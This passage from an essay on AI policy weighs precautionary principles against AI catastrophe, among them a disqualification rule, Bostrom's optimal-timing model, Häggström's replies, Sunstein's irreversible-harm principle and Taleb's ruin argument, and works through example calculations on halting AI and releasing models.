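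The disqualification rule is more like the version with a limit, since it lets an activity continue if there is a credible bound that is low enough. This version respects transitivity but has a different problem. Suppose the limit is 1%, and two unrelated AI systems each have a 0.6% chance of causing a catastrophe. A regulator who considers them separately could approve both. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is

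1 - (0.994 × 0.994) ≈ 1.2%

The regulator would therefore have to reject the two systems as a pair. This violates a principle that Stefánsson calls sub-alternative dominance. If people prefer each part of one plan to the matching part of another, and the parts do not affect one another, they should prefer the first plan as a whole.

A defender can give up this principle more easily than transitivity, and Stefánsson accepts that violating it may not be irrational. He thinks the main drawback is practical, because a regulator could not safely judge each system as it arrived and would have to consider every system it might ever approve. A government could reduce this problem by limiting the total risk and allocating a share to each system. Stefánsson grants that a limit could avoid the conflict if it varied enough, but he doubts that such a limit could offer practical guidance. Sharing out the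 total would be difficult when nobody knows how many systems there will be, but any limit on risk would have this administrative problem, including one based on precise probabilities.

Stefánsson's results do not apply to complete ignorance, in which people cannot even say that one outcome is more likely than another. This exemption is of little help to defenders of the disqualification rule, because testers may be unable to calculate the risk from an AI agent but still know that it is more dangerous with internet access than without.

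### Deep uncertainty and values that people cannot compare

Stewart extends Peterson's results to cases in which people cannot compare the likelihoods or the values at stake, and assumes much less than Peterson did. People only have to find at least one option acceptable in any set they face. They do not have to rank all their options or compare every pair of likelihoods.

The rule in his first theorem accepts both of two options if their total chances of catastrophe are equal, regardless of their ordinary benefits or how bad each catastrophe would be. Suppose two systems each have a 1% chance of catastrophe. The first has a 0.9% chance of causing civilisation to collapse and a 0.1% chance of causing extinction, and the second has the reverse. The rule accepts both. But if extinction is worse than collapse, and people should prefer an option that makes the worse outcome less likely, only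 the first system is acceptable. A defender can avoid this conflict by dropping the claim that equal totals make options equally acceptable.

The second theorem has two conditions. The first is that people should never accept an option that is sufficiently more likely than the alternative to cause a catastrophe. The second is that they may accept such an option in at least one case where both options have the same possible outcomes. These conditions contradict each other, and the theorem is interesting mainly because it assumes so little else. It shows that saying lives and money are impossible to compare doesn't help defend the first condition, because people can find an option acceptable without comparing them. Anyone who keeps the first condition has to deny that there is even one case of the kind the second describes.

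Stefánsson considers a complete refusal to accept a higher risk for a larger benefit too implausible to discuss seriously. The disqualification rule allows this trade-off if both risks are credibly below the limit, and forbids it only when there is no such bound, so the second theorem does not refute the rule.

Stewart also describes a way to combine trade-offs with precaution. People first keep every option that has the best expected result on at least one credible estimate of the probabilities. Among these, they choose the option whose lowest expected result is highest. Suppose the credible estimates of extinction from superintelligence range from one in a billion to 20%, and extinction would be a thousand times as bad as the gains would be good. If halting has a value of zero, building a superintelligence has an expected value of almost 1 on the lowest estimate. On the highest it is

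(0.8 × 1) - (0.2 × 1,000) = -199.2

Both options pass the first step, and the second step selects halting because its worst result is zero. If new evidence reduced the highest estimate to 0.05%, building would have the better expected result at every probability in the range, so halting would fail the first step.

This method favours a halt for much the same reason as the disqualification rule, because nobody can rule out a high risk, but it also takes account of benefits. If the gains were 300 times as large, building would have an expected value of 40 even at a 20% risk, so the method would recommend going ahead, while the disqualification rule would still forbid it. Someone who finds that prohibition unacceptable has a reason to prefer Stewart's method, although the disqualification rule is consistent.

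### Applying the rule to its own remedy

Requiring a risk to be realistically possible excludes the hostile aliens but does not fully answer Sunstein, who already assumed that a risk needs some scientific plausibility. Steel points out that a precaution may have harmful effects that pass the same threshold. The principle would then recommend both taking the precaution and rejecting it.

Steel therefore adds a consistency requirement, that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. For instance, the principle could not justify invading Iraq in 2003 if every version that supported the invasion would also have opposed it. He also requires efficiency, which means choosing the less costly of the precautions that pass this test. Together these requirements make up his account of proportionality, the idea that the strength of a precaution should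 match how plausible and severe the threat is.

With these additions, the disqualification rule would require people to stop an activity if it poses a credible threat of catastrophe, nobody can show that the chance is acceptably low, and stopping does not pose a threat of the same kind. This version avoids the objections based on bare possibility and does not automatically forbid every option. For example, it allows an AI system that only reads medical scans.

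Efficiency would also stop governments from banning a system when a less drastic measure is enough. If restricting access to a model brought its risk below a credible bound, the model could stay in use. But if nobody could show that the restrictions worked, the risk would remain unbounded and the case for a ban would stand. Turner and Hartzell note that precautions can include plans to repair damage afterwards, but nobody could carry them out after extinction.

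To be consistent, people who use the rule to support a ban on AI would also have to apply it to the ban. If halting AI also posed a credible threat of catastrophe that nobody could bound, the rule could justify neither halting nor continuing. Steel allows people to adjust the principle to the case, so they might ask for stronger evidence and find that only one of the threats still qualifies. If both still qualified, a government would have to compare them in some other way.

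## Does halting AI carry unquantifiable risks of its own?

Some critics argue that halting AI would fail the test that the disqualification rule sets for AI itself, an argument known as the symmetry objection.

1. Under the rule, an activity is intolerable whenever nobody can credibly bound its chance of causing a catastrophe.
2. Halting AI could lead to a catastrophe, and nobody can bound the chance of that either.
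3. The rule therefore condemns the halt as well as the technology.

The objection therefore depends on whether there is a credible way for a halt to end in catastrophe.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. He calls them "many and quite plausible" but gives little evidence for them, and several, such as a recession, would fall well short of a catastrophe. The evidence for the more serious ones varies greatly in strength.

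### Deaths and disasters that AI might prevent

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom expects that a superintelligence could develop cures for all diseases and restore old people to youthful health. If he is right, a ten-year halt might result in as many as 620 million deaths that a superintelligence could have prevented.

The number of deaths is well established, but the share that AI could prevent is speculative. Bostrom himself doubts that systems just short of general intelligence would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. The same obstacles could slow cures developed by a superintelligence.

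It is also unclear whether these deaths would count as a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a disaster that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Ordinary deaths over five years come to about 310 million, or 4% of the population, so a halt would fall short of that threshold even if AI could have prevented all of them. A defender of the disqualification rule could therefore call the deaths a non-catastrophic harm of halting and deny that the rule contradicts itself. But the rule gives no weight to such harms, and its disregard for hundreds of millions of deaths is a strong reason to doubt it.

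Other threats to human survival fit the symmetry objection better. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence with the right goals could help people avoid wars and counter new biological weapons. The value of this protection depends on how large the other threats are. Suppose they carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year and a superintelligence would remove them. A fifty-year halt would then expose humanity to a risk of

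1 - 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

If only survival mattered, the halt would be worthwhile as long as it reduced the risk from AI itself by more than about five percentage points. But the 0.1% is invented, and a real figure would be hard to defend. AI could also make the other risks worse. Bostrom warns that systems just short of general intelligence might help more people make biological weapons. Superintelligence might well reduce the other risks on balance, but this is only a hope, because nobody has built it.

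### Racing, sudden progress and enforcement

A halt could also give the lead to a less careful developer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimated that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. It estimated that a joint American and Chinese pause without worldwide enforcement might gain a couple of years. Because the institute supports a halt, its estimates are more persuasive evidence that a unilateral pause would achieve little.

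They are weaker evidence that a pause would make catastrophe more likely. A pause would do so only if the country that took the lead accepted greater risks than the one it replaced. Chinese leaders have as much reason as American ones to avoid destroying the world, so a change in which country leads might make little difference. A pause that exempted national security work is more worrying, because it could move AI development into secret military programmes with less public oversight.

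Another danger is a sudden jump in capabilities when the pause ends. If governments stopped large training runs but research and chip production continued, developers could afterwards combine years of improvements in a single system. People would have had no chance to adapt to the weaker systems in between. According to the Institute's proposal, the number of operations needed to train an AI system to a given level has been falling about threefold each year. Over five years that comes to

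3⁵ = 243

A training run of 10²⁴ operations, the most the proposal would allow, could then achieve what would have taken about 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations at the start. The trend might slow if researchers could not test ideas in large training runs, but the proposal would also ban research on better algorithms, on the grounds that continued progress is a serious enough threat.

Such a ban would require extensive powers. The proposal would prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 leading AI chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Intelligence agencies would search for hidden chips, and officials would interview researchers with the skills to break the rules. There are probably thousands or tens of thousands of such researchers.

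Bostrom fears that this kind of apparatus could push the world towards totalitarianism. The researchers behind the proposal accept that governments could abuse it but think the current AI race is more dangerous, since it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. They also point out that governments already inspect nuclear facilities and restrict publication of nuclear research. Those precedents are reassuring only while dangerous AI requires large, specialised data centres. If the research ban failed and ordinary computers became powerful enough, officials would have to monitor people's homes or stop enforcing the rules.

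Enforcement could also start a war. Under the proposal, countries would begin with diplomacy and sanctions against anyone building superintelligence, but could escalate to other ways of disrupting the work. If they attacked data centres in a nuclear-armed country, that country might retaliate. This is probably the most credible way for a halt to cause a catastrophe, because it requires only existing technology. Nobody can put a reliable limit on its probability. But the AI race could cause a war too, for example if one country feared that a rival's AI was about to make its nuclear deterrent useless.

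### Bostrom's model

Some opponents of superintelligence compare building it to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because forgoing superintelligence would not keep people safe the way refusing to play Russian roulette does. Everyone now alive would still die of something, most of them within a few decades.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching increases life expectancy when

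(1 - *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 97%

If a successful launch added only 20 years, the limit would be much lower:

(1 - *x*) × 60 > 40, which means *x* < 33%

The general formula also allows for changes in the quality of life:

*x* < 1 - (*q*₀ × *m*₁) ÷ (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

Here *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of life before and after. If life became both 20 years longer and twice as good, the limit would rise from 33% to 67%.

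People could also wait while researchers make AI safer. In Bostrom's next model, the risk starts at *p*₀ and falls by a fixed proportion each year, while people continue to die at the usual rate. The delay that maximises life expectancy, in years, is

*t* = (1 ÷ *r*) × ln[*p*₀ × (*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ - *m*₁)]

where *r* is the continuous rate at which the risk falls. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately. For a risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105 and the expression is about 1.07, so the best delay is eight months. The table gives other results.

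| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 31.4 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years in place of 31.4. A reader who commented on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* spotted the mistake, and the formula confirms the correction.)

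Long delays make sense in this model only when the initial risk is high and safety research is slow but still useful. If research is fast, a short delay is enough, and if it achieves almost nothing, many people die waiting for little benefit.

Bostrom's refinements can change the best launch date by decades. Suppose the initial risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year. In the basic model, it is best to launch immediately. If people value each later year of life 3% less than the one before, the best delay becomes 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, it is again best to launch immediately. Adding a moderate aversion to risk then makes the best delay 4.4 years. Someone using the model to set policy would therefore have to defend a discount rate and an attitude to risk on behalf of the whole world.

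Bostrom distinguishes the years before anyone has built general AI from a deliberate pause afterwards. He assumes that safety research will go fastest at the start of that pause, when researchers can study the actual system and use it in their work. His suggested strategy, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is therefore to move quickly towards general AI and then be ready to pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

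*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives a good reason to doubt this plan. Some safety problems might take researchers decades to solve, and a race would leave little chance of a pause that long. A company that reached general AI just ahead of its rivals might be unable to take the pause the plan depends on. Bostrom acknowledges that the leading developer is now only months ahead.

### What the model takes for granted

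The model needs a figure for the risk, and supporters of the disqualification rule say nobody has one. Even when Bostrom treats the risk as unknown, he assigns equal probability to seven values between 1% and 99%, which average 50%. Sunstein's objection to treating unknown possibilities as equally likely applies here too.

This is less of a problem for the simplest model than it seems. A government that accepted a limit of 97% would only need to know that the risk was below that, and most published estimates are far lower. But the high limit depends on the expected gains, which the model takes as given. In reply to readers' comments, Bostrom wrote that he had picked 1,400 years "somewhat arbitrarily" to illustrate his point.

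Suppose that a superintelligence that did not kill everyone had only a 1% chance of extending life expectancy to 1,400 years, and otherwise left it at 40. The average would be

(0.01 × 1,400) + (0.99 × 40) = 53.6 years

and the acceptable risk would fall to 1 - (40 ÷ 53.6), or about 25%. Nobody can credibly bound the chance of such a medical breakthrough either. It would be inconsistent to dismiss estimates of the danger as guesswork while relying on estimates of the benefits that have no better support.

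Longer lives also do more to justify the risk than greater wealth does. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a world in which the chance of extinction rises as AI makes people richer. The risk worth accepting is much smaller if the value of extra consumption falls sharply as people get richer, because people who already have plenty would be risking their lives for little gain.

In his model, Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist and leaves future generations to later work. He states that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

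### Häggström's reply

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that these limits do not excuse the conclusions. Bostrom's earlier work helped make concern for the far future a field of study, and Häggström thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing only the part of the analysis that favours haste. Policymakers could easily remember the surgery comparison and forget the qualifications.

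Counting future generations changes the results considerably. The reader who corrected the table also calculated how long people should wait if they would give up 10% of their life expectancy to make it more likely that future generations exist. With an initial risk of 20% falling by 10% a year, the delay rises from eight months to 11 years. The longer delay lowers the risk from about 19% to 6%, and life expectancy is still about 1,000 years.

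In the model, one person's death also counts the same whether or not everyone else survives. Bostrom notes that *x* can stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A launch certain to kill a fifth of humanity would then rate the same as one with a 20% chance of killing everybody. People who care whether humanity survives would consider the second launch far worse, because the first disaster would leave survivors who could have descendants.

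Häggström next objects that the model is mostly about well-being and largely leaves out people's actual preferences. He suspects that most ordinary people, if asked, would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in return for living to 1,000. He offers no survey to support this, and people who are seriously ill might answer differently. Bostrom does consider preferences about other people's welfare, but only when those people are already alive. He thinks that old people's concern for their grandchildren and young people's concern for their parents may roughly cancel out.

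Häggström also argues that nobody should launch a superintelligence without the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. This counts against the surgery comparison, since a surgeon normally operates only on a patient who has agreed to the risk.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, instead compares an AI company to a taxi driver who offers to jump across an opening bridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing the passenger and their family. Häggström thinks the company has even more reason for restraint, because it cannot give a reliable probability of disaster, puts far more lives at stake, and has not asked for permission. Bostrom could answer that AI might save people's lives, whereas the jump would save only a few minutes.

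The 2025 paper also discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction from AI that a person would accept. Aaronson put his own at 2%, partly because AI might protect humanity from other threats. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If 35 models each carried an independent 2% risk, the chance that at least one caused extinction would be

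1 - 0.98³⁵ ≈ 51%

He does not give a Faust parameter of his own. He puts the present risk well into double-digit percentages, and thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a system.

The paper is more cautious about consent than the later post. In medicine, informed consent means that each patient can refuse. Extending that right to everyone affected by a technology would let a single person veto it, so Häggström asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. This standard is more practical, but it applies to a halt as well, because a worldwide ban would affect patients who never agreed to wait for a cure. Häggström cites polls suggesting that most people in Western countries would like to slow AI down, which is some evidence of consent there, but not elsewhere.

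Häggström does not offer a rival model. In another post, he declined to offer a calculation about a world with superintelligent AI because he thought the uncertainties were so large that it would only be decoration. His position is consistent, but it leaves him relying on judgements about consent and the burden of proof to decide how long a halt should last.

### Whether halting is less dangerous

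A defender of the disqualification rule can accept that halting AI carries risks and still argue that these risks differ from the risk of extinction, partly because people can lift a halt if it proves to be a mistake. Keeping a choice open has a value of its own, but only if people remain able and willing to use it.

Bostrom describes how a temporary ban could become permanent. Those in charge might keep postponing its end, like a swimmer who fully intends to get into cold water but always prefers to wait another minute. Even if each of them were consistent, the people in power would usually be healthy enough to favour further delay, and so would their successors. The conditions for lifting the ban could also prolong it. The Institute's proposed conditions include many years of success in safety research, and governments might add solutions to unemployment and the concentration of power.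 An official who wanted to keep the ban could nearly always find an unmet condition.

For people who care about the far future, a lasting halt to AI might itself be a catastrophe. The forum post *longtermists should worry about ai not being developed* describes the benefits lost by never having advanced AI as astronomical. A lasting ban could deprive many future generations of better lives, even if humanity survived.

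Later generations could repeal most bans on AI, but nobody could reverse extinction. Bostrom accepts that competition would probably prevent endless delay if several developers remained free to act. A ban is most likely to become permanent if it is worldwide and tightly enforced, especially if a government uses its new powers to suppress opposition. Such a ban might be nearly as hard to reverse as the disaster it was meant to prevent. Even if a ban were repealed, that would not help people who had died while waiting for AI's benefits.

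The losses from delay are also more familiar. Health services know how many people die of cancer or heart disease each year, so a government can estimate the maximum number of deaths from these diseases that a delay could cause. The only limit it can put on deaths from a disaster caused by superintelligence is the whole population.

But measuring a loss does not make it smaller. If AI could have prevented even a tenth of all deaths, each year of delay would mean about six million more deaths. A government might reasonably accept a small unknown risk to avoid a known loss on that scale. A halt also carries less familiar dangers, such as a war over data centres or a world government that never gives up its powers, and there are no mortality data from which to estimate them.

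The symmetry objection is strongest against a permanent worldwide ban, and governments have other choices. The leading developer could use its advantage to take extra precautions until a rival caught up. The United States and China could suspend their largest training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their data centres were idle. Bostrom thinks both options might avoid some of the dangers of a longer ban. Even the Institute's much stricter proposal would allow people to keep using existing AI and to develop self-driving cars and other specialised systems, so a halt need not deprive people of all the benefits of AI.

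But these limited measures may fail to prevent the catastrophe. A pause may come too late if someone has already built a dangerous system, since officials would then have to control every copy of it as well as the training of new ones. Nobody knows how to recognise that point in advance, so the Institute wants to stop early. Stopping early means a longer halt, with more deaths from disease and more time for the ban to become permanent or for rivals to evade it.

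If the early halt and the late pause both carry a credible chance of catastrophe that nobody can bound, the disqualification rule cannot settle the choice between them. A government could still prefer the option whose likely mistakes it could correct, but it would be relying on a different principle.

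## Principles limited to catastrophic or irreversible harm

A narrower kind of precaution applies only to harm that is catastrophic or irreversible. A government follows it when it prefers mistakes it can correct. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein proposed a principle for each kind of harm. Four years earlier, he had objected that strong precaution forbids every option.

### From expected losses to worst cases

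Under the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators should take special precautions against worst-case scenarios when a catastrophe is possible. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, gives three reasons for it. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future. Regulators sometimes face Knightian uncertainty, where they have no probabilities for the possible outcomes.

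The failure to appreciate expected losses supports a modest version of the principle, in which regulators only have to count unlikely catastrophes properly. Suppose a hazard has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing all eight billion people. The expected loss is

8,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 80,000 deaths a year

Someone who would dismiss a 1 in 100,000 chance might take very seriously a hazard that killed 80,000 people every year. But calculating expected deaths requires a probability, so this comparison doesn't support the disqualification rule.

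The tendency to delay supports a stronger measure, such as a standing rule in favour of precaution that politicians would find hard to set aside. Sunstein's main example is climate change, where most of the people who pay for cutting emissions will die before the full benefits arrive. This reason is weaker for AI if a catastrophe could come within a few years. Regulators might also spend more than the expected loss, as homeowners do when they buy fire insurance.

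Worst cases become decisive only when regulators cannot assign probabilities and so cannot calculate an expected loss. They may then have reason to follow maximin, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, though Sunstein still wants them to consider what they would give up by doing so.

### Paying to learn before acting

Under Sunstein's Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who do not know how large or how likely an irreversible harm is should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. The term comes from finance. An investor might buy land with gold under it even if the gold currently costs too much to extract, because they can mine it if the cost falls. Option value is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more.

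The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher applied the idea to nature in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). As Sunstein (2008) recounts in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, they imagined authorities who must decide whether to preserve a virgin redwood forest or open it to clear-cut logging before they know the costs and benefits. The authorities can preserve the forest this year and still log it next year, but they cannot log it first and preserve it later. Arrow and Fisher therefore counted the loss of that choice as a cost of logging.

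A company deciding whether to release an AI system could reason the same way. In this invented example, waiting costs 10 and reveals whether the system is safe.

| | If the system is safe | If the system is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 100 | -1,000 |
| Wait, and release only if it is safe | 90 | -10 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 |

If *p* is the chance that the system is harmful, the expected results are

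Release now: 100 × (1 - *p*) - 1,000 × *p* = 100 - 1,100*p*

Wait: 90 × (1 - *p*) - 10 × *p* = 90 - 100*p*

Waiting is better than releasing now if *p* is above 1%, and better than never releasing if *p* is below 90%. The company therefore doesn't need to know whether the chance of harm is 2%, 20% or 80%, because it should wait in all three cases. Maximin would require it never to release the system, since 0 is better than -10.

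The gain of 100 does not affect the 1% threshold, because the company gets it either way if the system is safe. What matters is the cost of waiting divided by the loss that waiting could prevent:

10 ÷ 1,000 = 1%

If the possible loss were a million instead of a thousand, the threshold would fall to 0.001%. A short delay is therefore much easier to justify than a permanent ban, which gives up the 100 altogether.

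The result no longer holds if the company learns nothing while it waits, because it then faces the same choice as before but has lost 10. Releasing the system after waiting would be worth 90 - 1,100*p*, always 10 less than releasing it at the start, and abandoning it would be worth -10 instead of 0. The company should release now if *p* is below about 9% (100 ÷ 1,100) and give up now if it is above. Without a credible estimate of *p*, it may be unable to tell which to do.

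Research might also succeed only some of the time. If *p* is 5%, releasing now is worth 45. Waiting is worth 85 if the company learns the answer and 35 if it does not, so waiting makes sense only if the chance of learning the answer is above

(45 - 35) ÷ (85 - 35) = 20%

A halt to AI development creates option value only if useful research can continue during it, which is a problem for supporters of a moratorium. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. That is reasonable for redwoods, which ecologists can study without cutting them down. But people may learn some of what they need to know about an AI system only by building or using it, and Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the system to study.

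### Lost flexibility and irreplaceable losses

Irreversibility justifies special precautions only if the change is for the worse and large enough to matter. Every decision is irreversible in a trivial sense, since a couple who spend July in Greece can never spend that July anywhere else. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent too, but nobody proposes special precautions against it.

Sunstein identifies two meanings of irreversibility when people apply the term to a serious loss, one of which is lost flexibility. This kind of irreversibility is a matter of degree, since people can restore some damaged forests if they spend enough. It underlies the idea of option value and justifies paying a premium to keep choices open.

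Irreversible harm can also mean the loss of something irreplaceable. If tigers died out, no sum of money would be equivalent to them, and an artificial watercourse is no substitute for a wild river. Sunstein does not conclude that such things are infinitely valuable, because people spend only limited amounts on protecting species or visiting friends. This meaning gives regulators a reason to treat the loss as more than a financial cost, but not a way to decide how much to spend preventing it.

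Human extinction would be irreversible in both senses, as an irreplaceable loss and as a loss of flexibility, but smaller AI harms may not be. If a faulty diagnostic system kills a patient, the loss is irreplaceable, but the hospital can still switch the system off. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to copy immediately loses the flexibility to withdraw it, even if nobody ever misuses it.

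### Irreversible losses on both sides

Precautions can also be irreversible. An OECD paper gives the example of investment in fishing fleets, which owners cannot readily convert to other uses. The same is true of much pollution-control equipment. The judge Richard Posner favoured modest early cuts in greenhouse gas emissions because they would create an option to slow warming more cheaply later. Others thought uncertainty was a reason to spend less at first, because nobody could recover the money if warming turned out to be mild. Fisher wrote that, in the abstract, it was not clear which conclusion followed.

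A moratorium on AI can also cause irreversible losses. Patients may die while it is in force, and the chips in a data centre left idle for five years will be obsolete. Sunstein also warns that the cost of keeping an option open may fall on the people least able to afford it.

For years, some American appeals courts followed something close to the disqualification rule. They presumed irreparable damage whenever a federal agency had failed to evaluate a project's environmental impact thoroughly, and would normally stop the project. They made an exception when stopping it could irreparably harm the environment, for instance when blocking a logging road might prevent workers from removing diseased trees and let the infection spread through a forest. In 1987 the Supreme Court rejected the presumption and told judges to weigh the harms on both sides, although it expected that a likely environmental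 injury would usually justify stopping the project.

Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, gave a better reason for stopping unassessed projects. He observed that officials are reluctant to tear down something they have nearly finished, so a late assessment may not change what they do. An AI company that has spent billions of dollars training a model will probably be as reluctant to abandon it. This is a reason to require an assessment before training starts, even if the company promises not to release the model until it has passed one.

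Keeping options open can also be a weakness. A company that expects pressure from rivals might do better to bind itself in advance to conditions for release, just as Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would not resist the Sirens.

### The ruin argument

The essayist and risk analyst Nassim Taleb, the philosopher Rupert Read and their colleagues would limit strong precaution to a still smaller class of harms. Their 2014 paper, *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, applies it only when harm could spread through a whole system and end in "ruin", a total loss from which the system cannot recover. Extinction is their main example. In such cases, they think nobody should act without near-certainty that the action is safe.

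They compare humanity to a gambler who goes broke and cannot return to the game. Someone may think it reasonable to take a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin once. But the same reasoning would justify taking it again, and the risks add up. After *n* independent exposures, the chance of ruin is

1 - 0.9999ⁿ

If each exposure carries an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin, the cumulative chance is 9.5% after 1,000 exposures, 63% after 10,000 and 99.3% after 50,000. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of ruin "as if it were inevitable".

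The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion requires that people keep taking the risk and that it does not shrink fast enough. Ten exposures carry a total risk of only about 0.1%. If each exposure were half as dangerous as the one before, the total could never exceed

1/10,000 + 1/20,000 + 1/40,000 + … = 0.02%

The argument therefore supports Häggström's warning against judging each AI model separately, but it doesn't show that a single small risk is intolerable.

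Taleb and colleagues also argue that the harm of extinction is infinite because it lasts forever. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite harm, gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh. When the statistician Andrew Gelman (2015) discussed the paper on his blog, one reader replied that the welfare of everyone who could ever live is finite, so extinction would prevent only a finite amount of good. Another suggested that the benefits might be infinite too.

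The method also fails to distinguish small dangers from large ones. A one-in-a-billion chance of extinction and a 50% chance both have an infinite expected loss, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer the smaller. It would be useless for choosing between two AI policies if each carried some chance of extinction.

Gelman was sceptical of arguments about the burden of proof but sympathetic to treating correlated risks separately. Car crashes kill a few people at a time, whereas an asteroid impact might leave no survivors to rebuild. This is a sound reason for special rules about extinction, and it does not require treating extinction as infinitely bad.

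The ruin argument is stricter than the disqualification rule in one respect. Taleb and colleagues apply it to both small and large probabilities, known or unknown, so a credible upper bound of one in a million might not satisfy them. But they apply it only to harm that can spread. They believe analysts can often establish this by studying how the parts of a system are connected, without calculating a probability.

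### The dispute over genetically modified crops

Taleb and colleagues illustrate the distinction with nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) crops. Scientists have studied nuclear accidents extensively, and the damage from a small number of reactors would be local, so governments can weigh the harms against the benefits. GM crops can breed with wild plants, after which nobody can separate the two. Farmers plant them over huge areas, and in 2014 GM varieties made up almost 90% of American corn. In traditional breeding, a harmful variety usually dies out locally before it can spread. Taleb and colleagues therefore want severe limits on GM crops but not on small amounts of nuclear power.

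Critics mostly attacked the biology. The NESS (2014), a sceptics' site, called the argument mathematically rigorous but too absolute and "biologically naive". The risk writer David Ropeik found that none of the studies cited in the paper pointed to ruin, the test that Taleb and his colleagues had set themselves (Genetic Literacy Project, *David Ropeik views Nassim Taleb’s odd views on GMOs*). This objection is serious because, even if some of the studies are evidence that GM food harms health, a health problem that doctors could detect and farmers could respond to is not extinction.

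Another article on the same advocacy site, the Genetic Literacy Project's *Nassim Taleb’s Precautionary Principle nonsense and warped “GMO” pseudo-category* (2015), objects that GM organisms are not a meaningful category. One of Gelman's readers similarly argued that altering a tomato with its own DNA is quite different from adding a gene from a fish. "AI" is at least as broad a category, and the danger of a superintelligence does not imply that a system for reading medical scans could cause ruin.

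Taleb and colleagues reply that people do not need a biologist to analyse the risk of ruin, just as they do not need a carpenter to analyse roulette. Another of Gelman's readers pointed out, however, that anyone who wants to know whether a particular wheel is fair should find out how it was built. Probability theory can show what follows if a harm can spread everywhere, but applying the realistic-possibility threshold also requires people who know the subject to judge whether the harm can spread that way.

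They are also quick to dismiss the benefits. They compare using GM crops to fight famine to playing Russian roulette to escape poverty, and say that hunger results from bad economic and agricultural policies. That reply works only if the danger is real and better policies are available. Otherwise, rejecting GM crops could leave people with less food. One of Gelman's readers cited a review that found GM crops had increased yields by an average of 22%.

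### Hartzell-Nichols's catastrophic principle

The philosopher Lauren Hartzell-Nichols, who co-wrote the reply to Manson's objection about imaginary catastrophes, later defended a Catastrophic Precautionary Principle for climate policy in *A Climate of Risk*. She warned against appealing to precaution too quickly to justify action, so she combined the principle with a framework for deciding what to do once a threat of catastrophe has been identified.

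Hartzell-Nichols has also argued that a precaution against one catastrophe is inappropriate if it could cause another. Some scientists have proposed cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight into space. If that could cause a catastrophe, she does not think it can count as a precaution against climate change. Sunstein would compare the losses on both sides, which might lead him to accept a dangerous remedy if it averted a much worse danger. Hartzell-Nichols's restriction gives clearer guidance, but it is less helpful if every effective remedy is dangerous.

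### Three decisions about AI

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, anyone can copy and modify the model, and the developer cannot get the copies back. If testers could find out within three months whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon, Sunstein's irreversible-harm principle would favour waiting, since the developer could still publish afterwards. The case for waiting is weaker if an equally capable model is already public, because waiting would then do little to prevent misuse.

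The principles about catastrophe apply to fewer models. A small translation model could not be recalled after release either, but releasing it would not threaten a catastrophe. Copies of a model can spread like GM seeds, but the ruin argument applies only if the harm could spread too. If a model might help people make weapons, keeping its weights private for a few months would also pass Hartzell-Nichols's test, because the delay is unlikely to cause a catastrophe itself.

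The developer could instead keep the weights on its own computers and offer the model to a few thousand customers. This limited release preserves most of the developer's flexibility and produces information that waiting might not. Taleb and colleagues approve of experiments whose failures stay local, because people learn from them. The disqualification rule could still forbid the release, even if the developer was ready to withdraw the model at the first sign of trouble.

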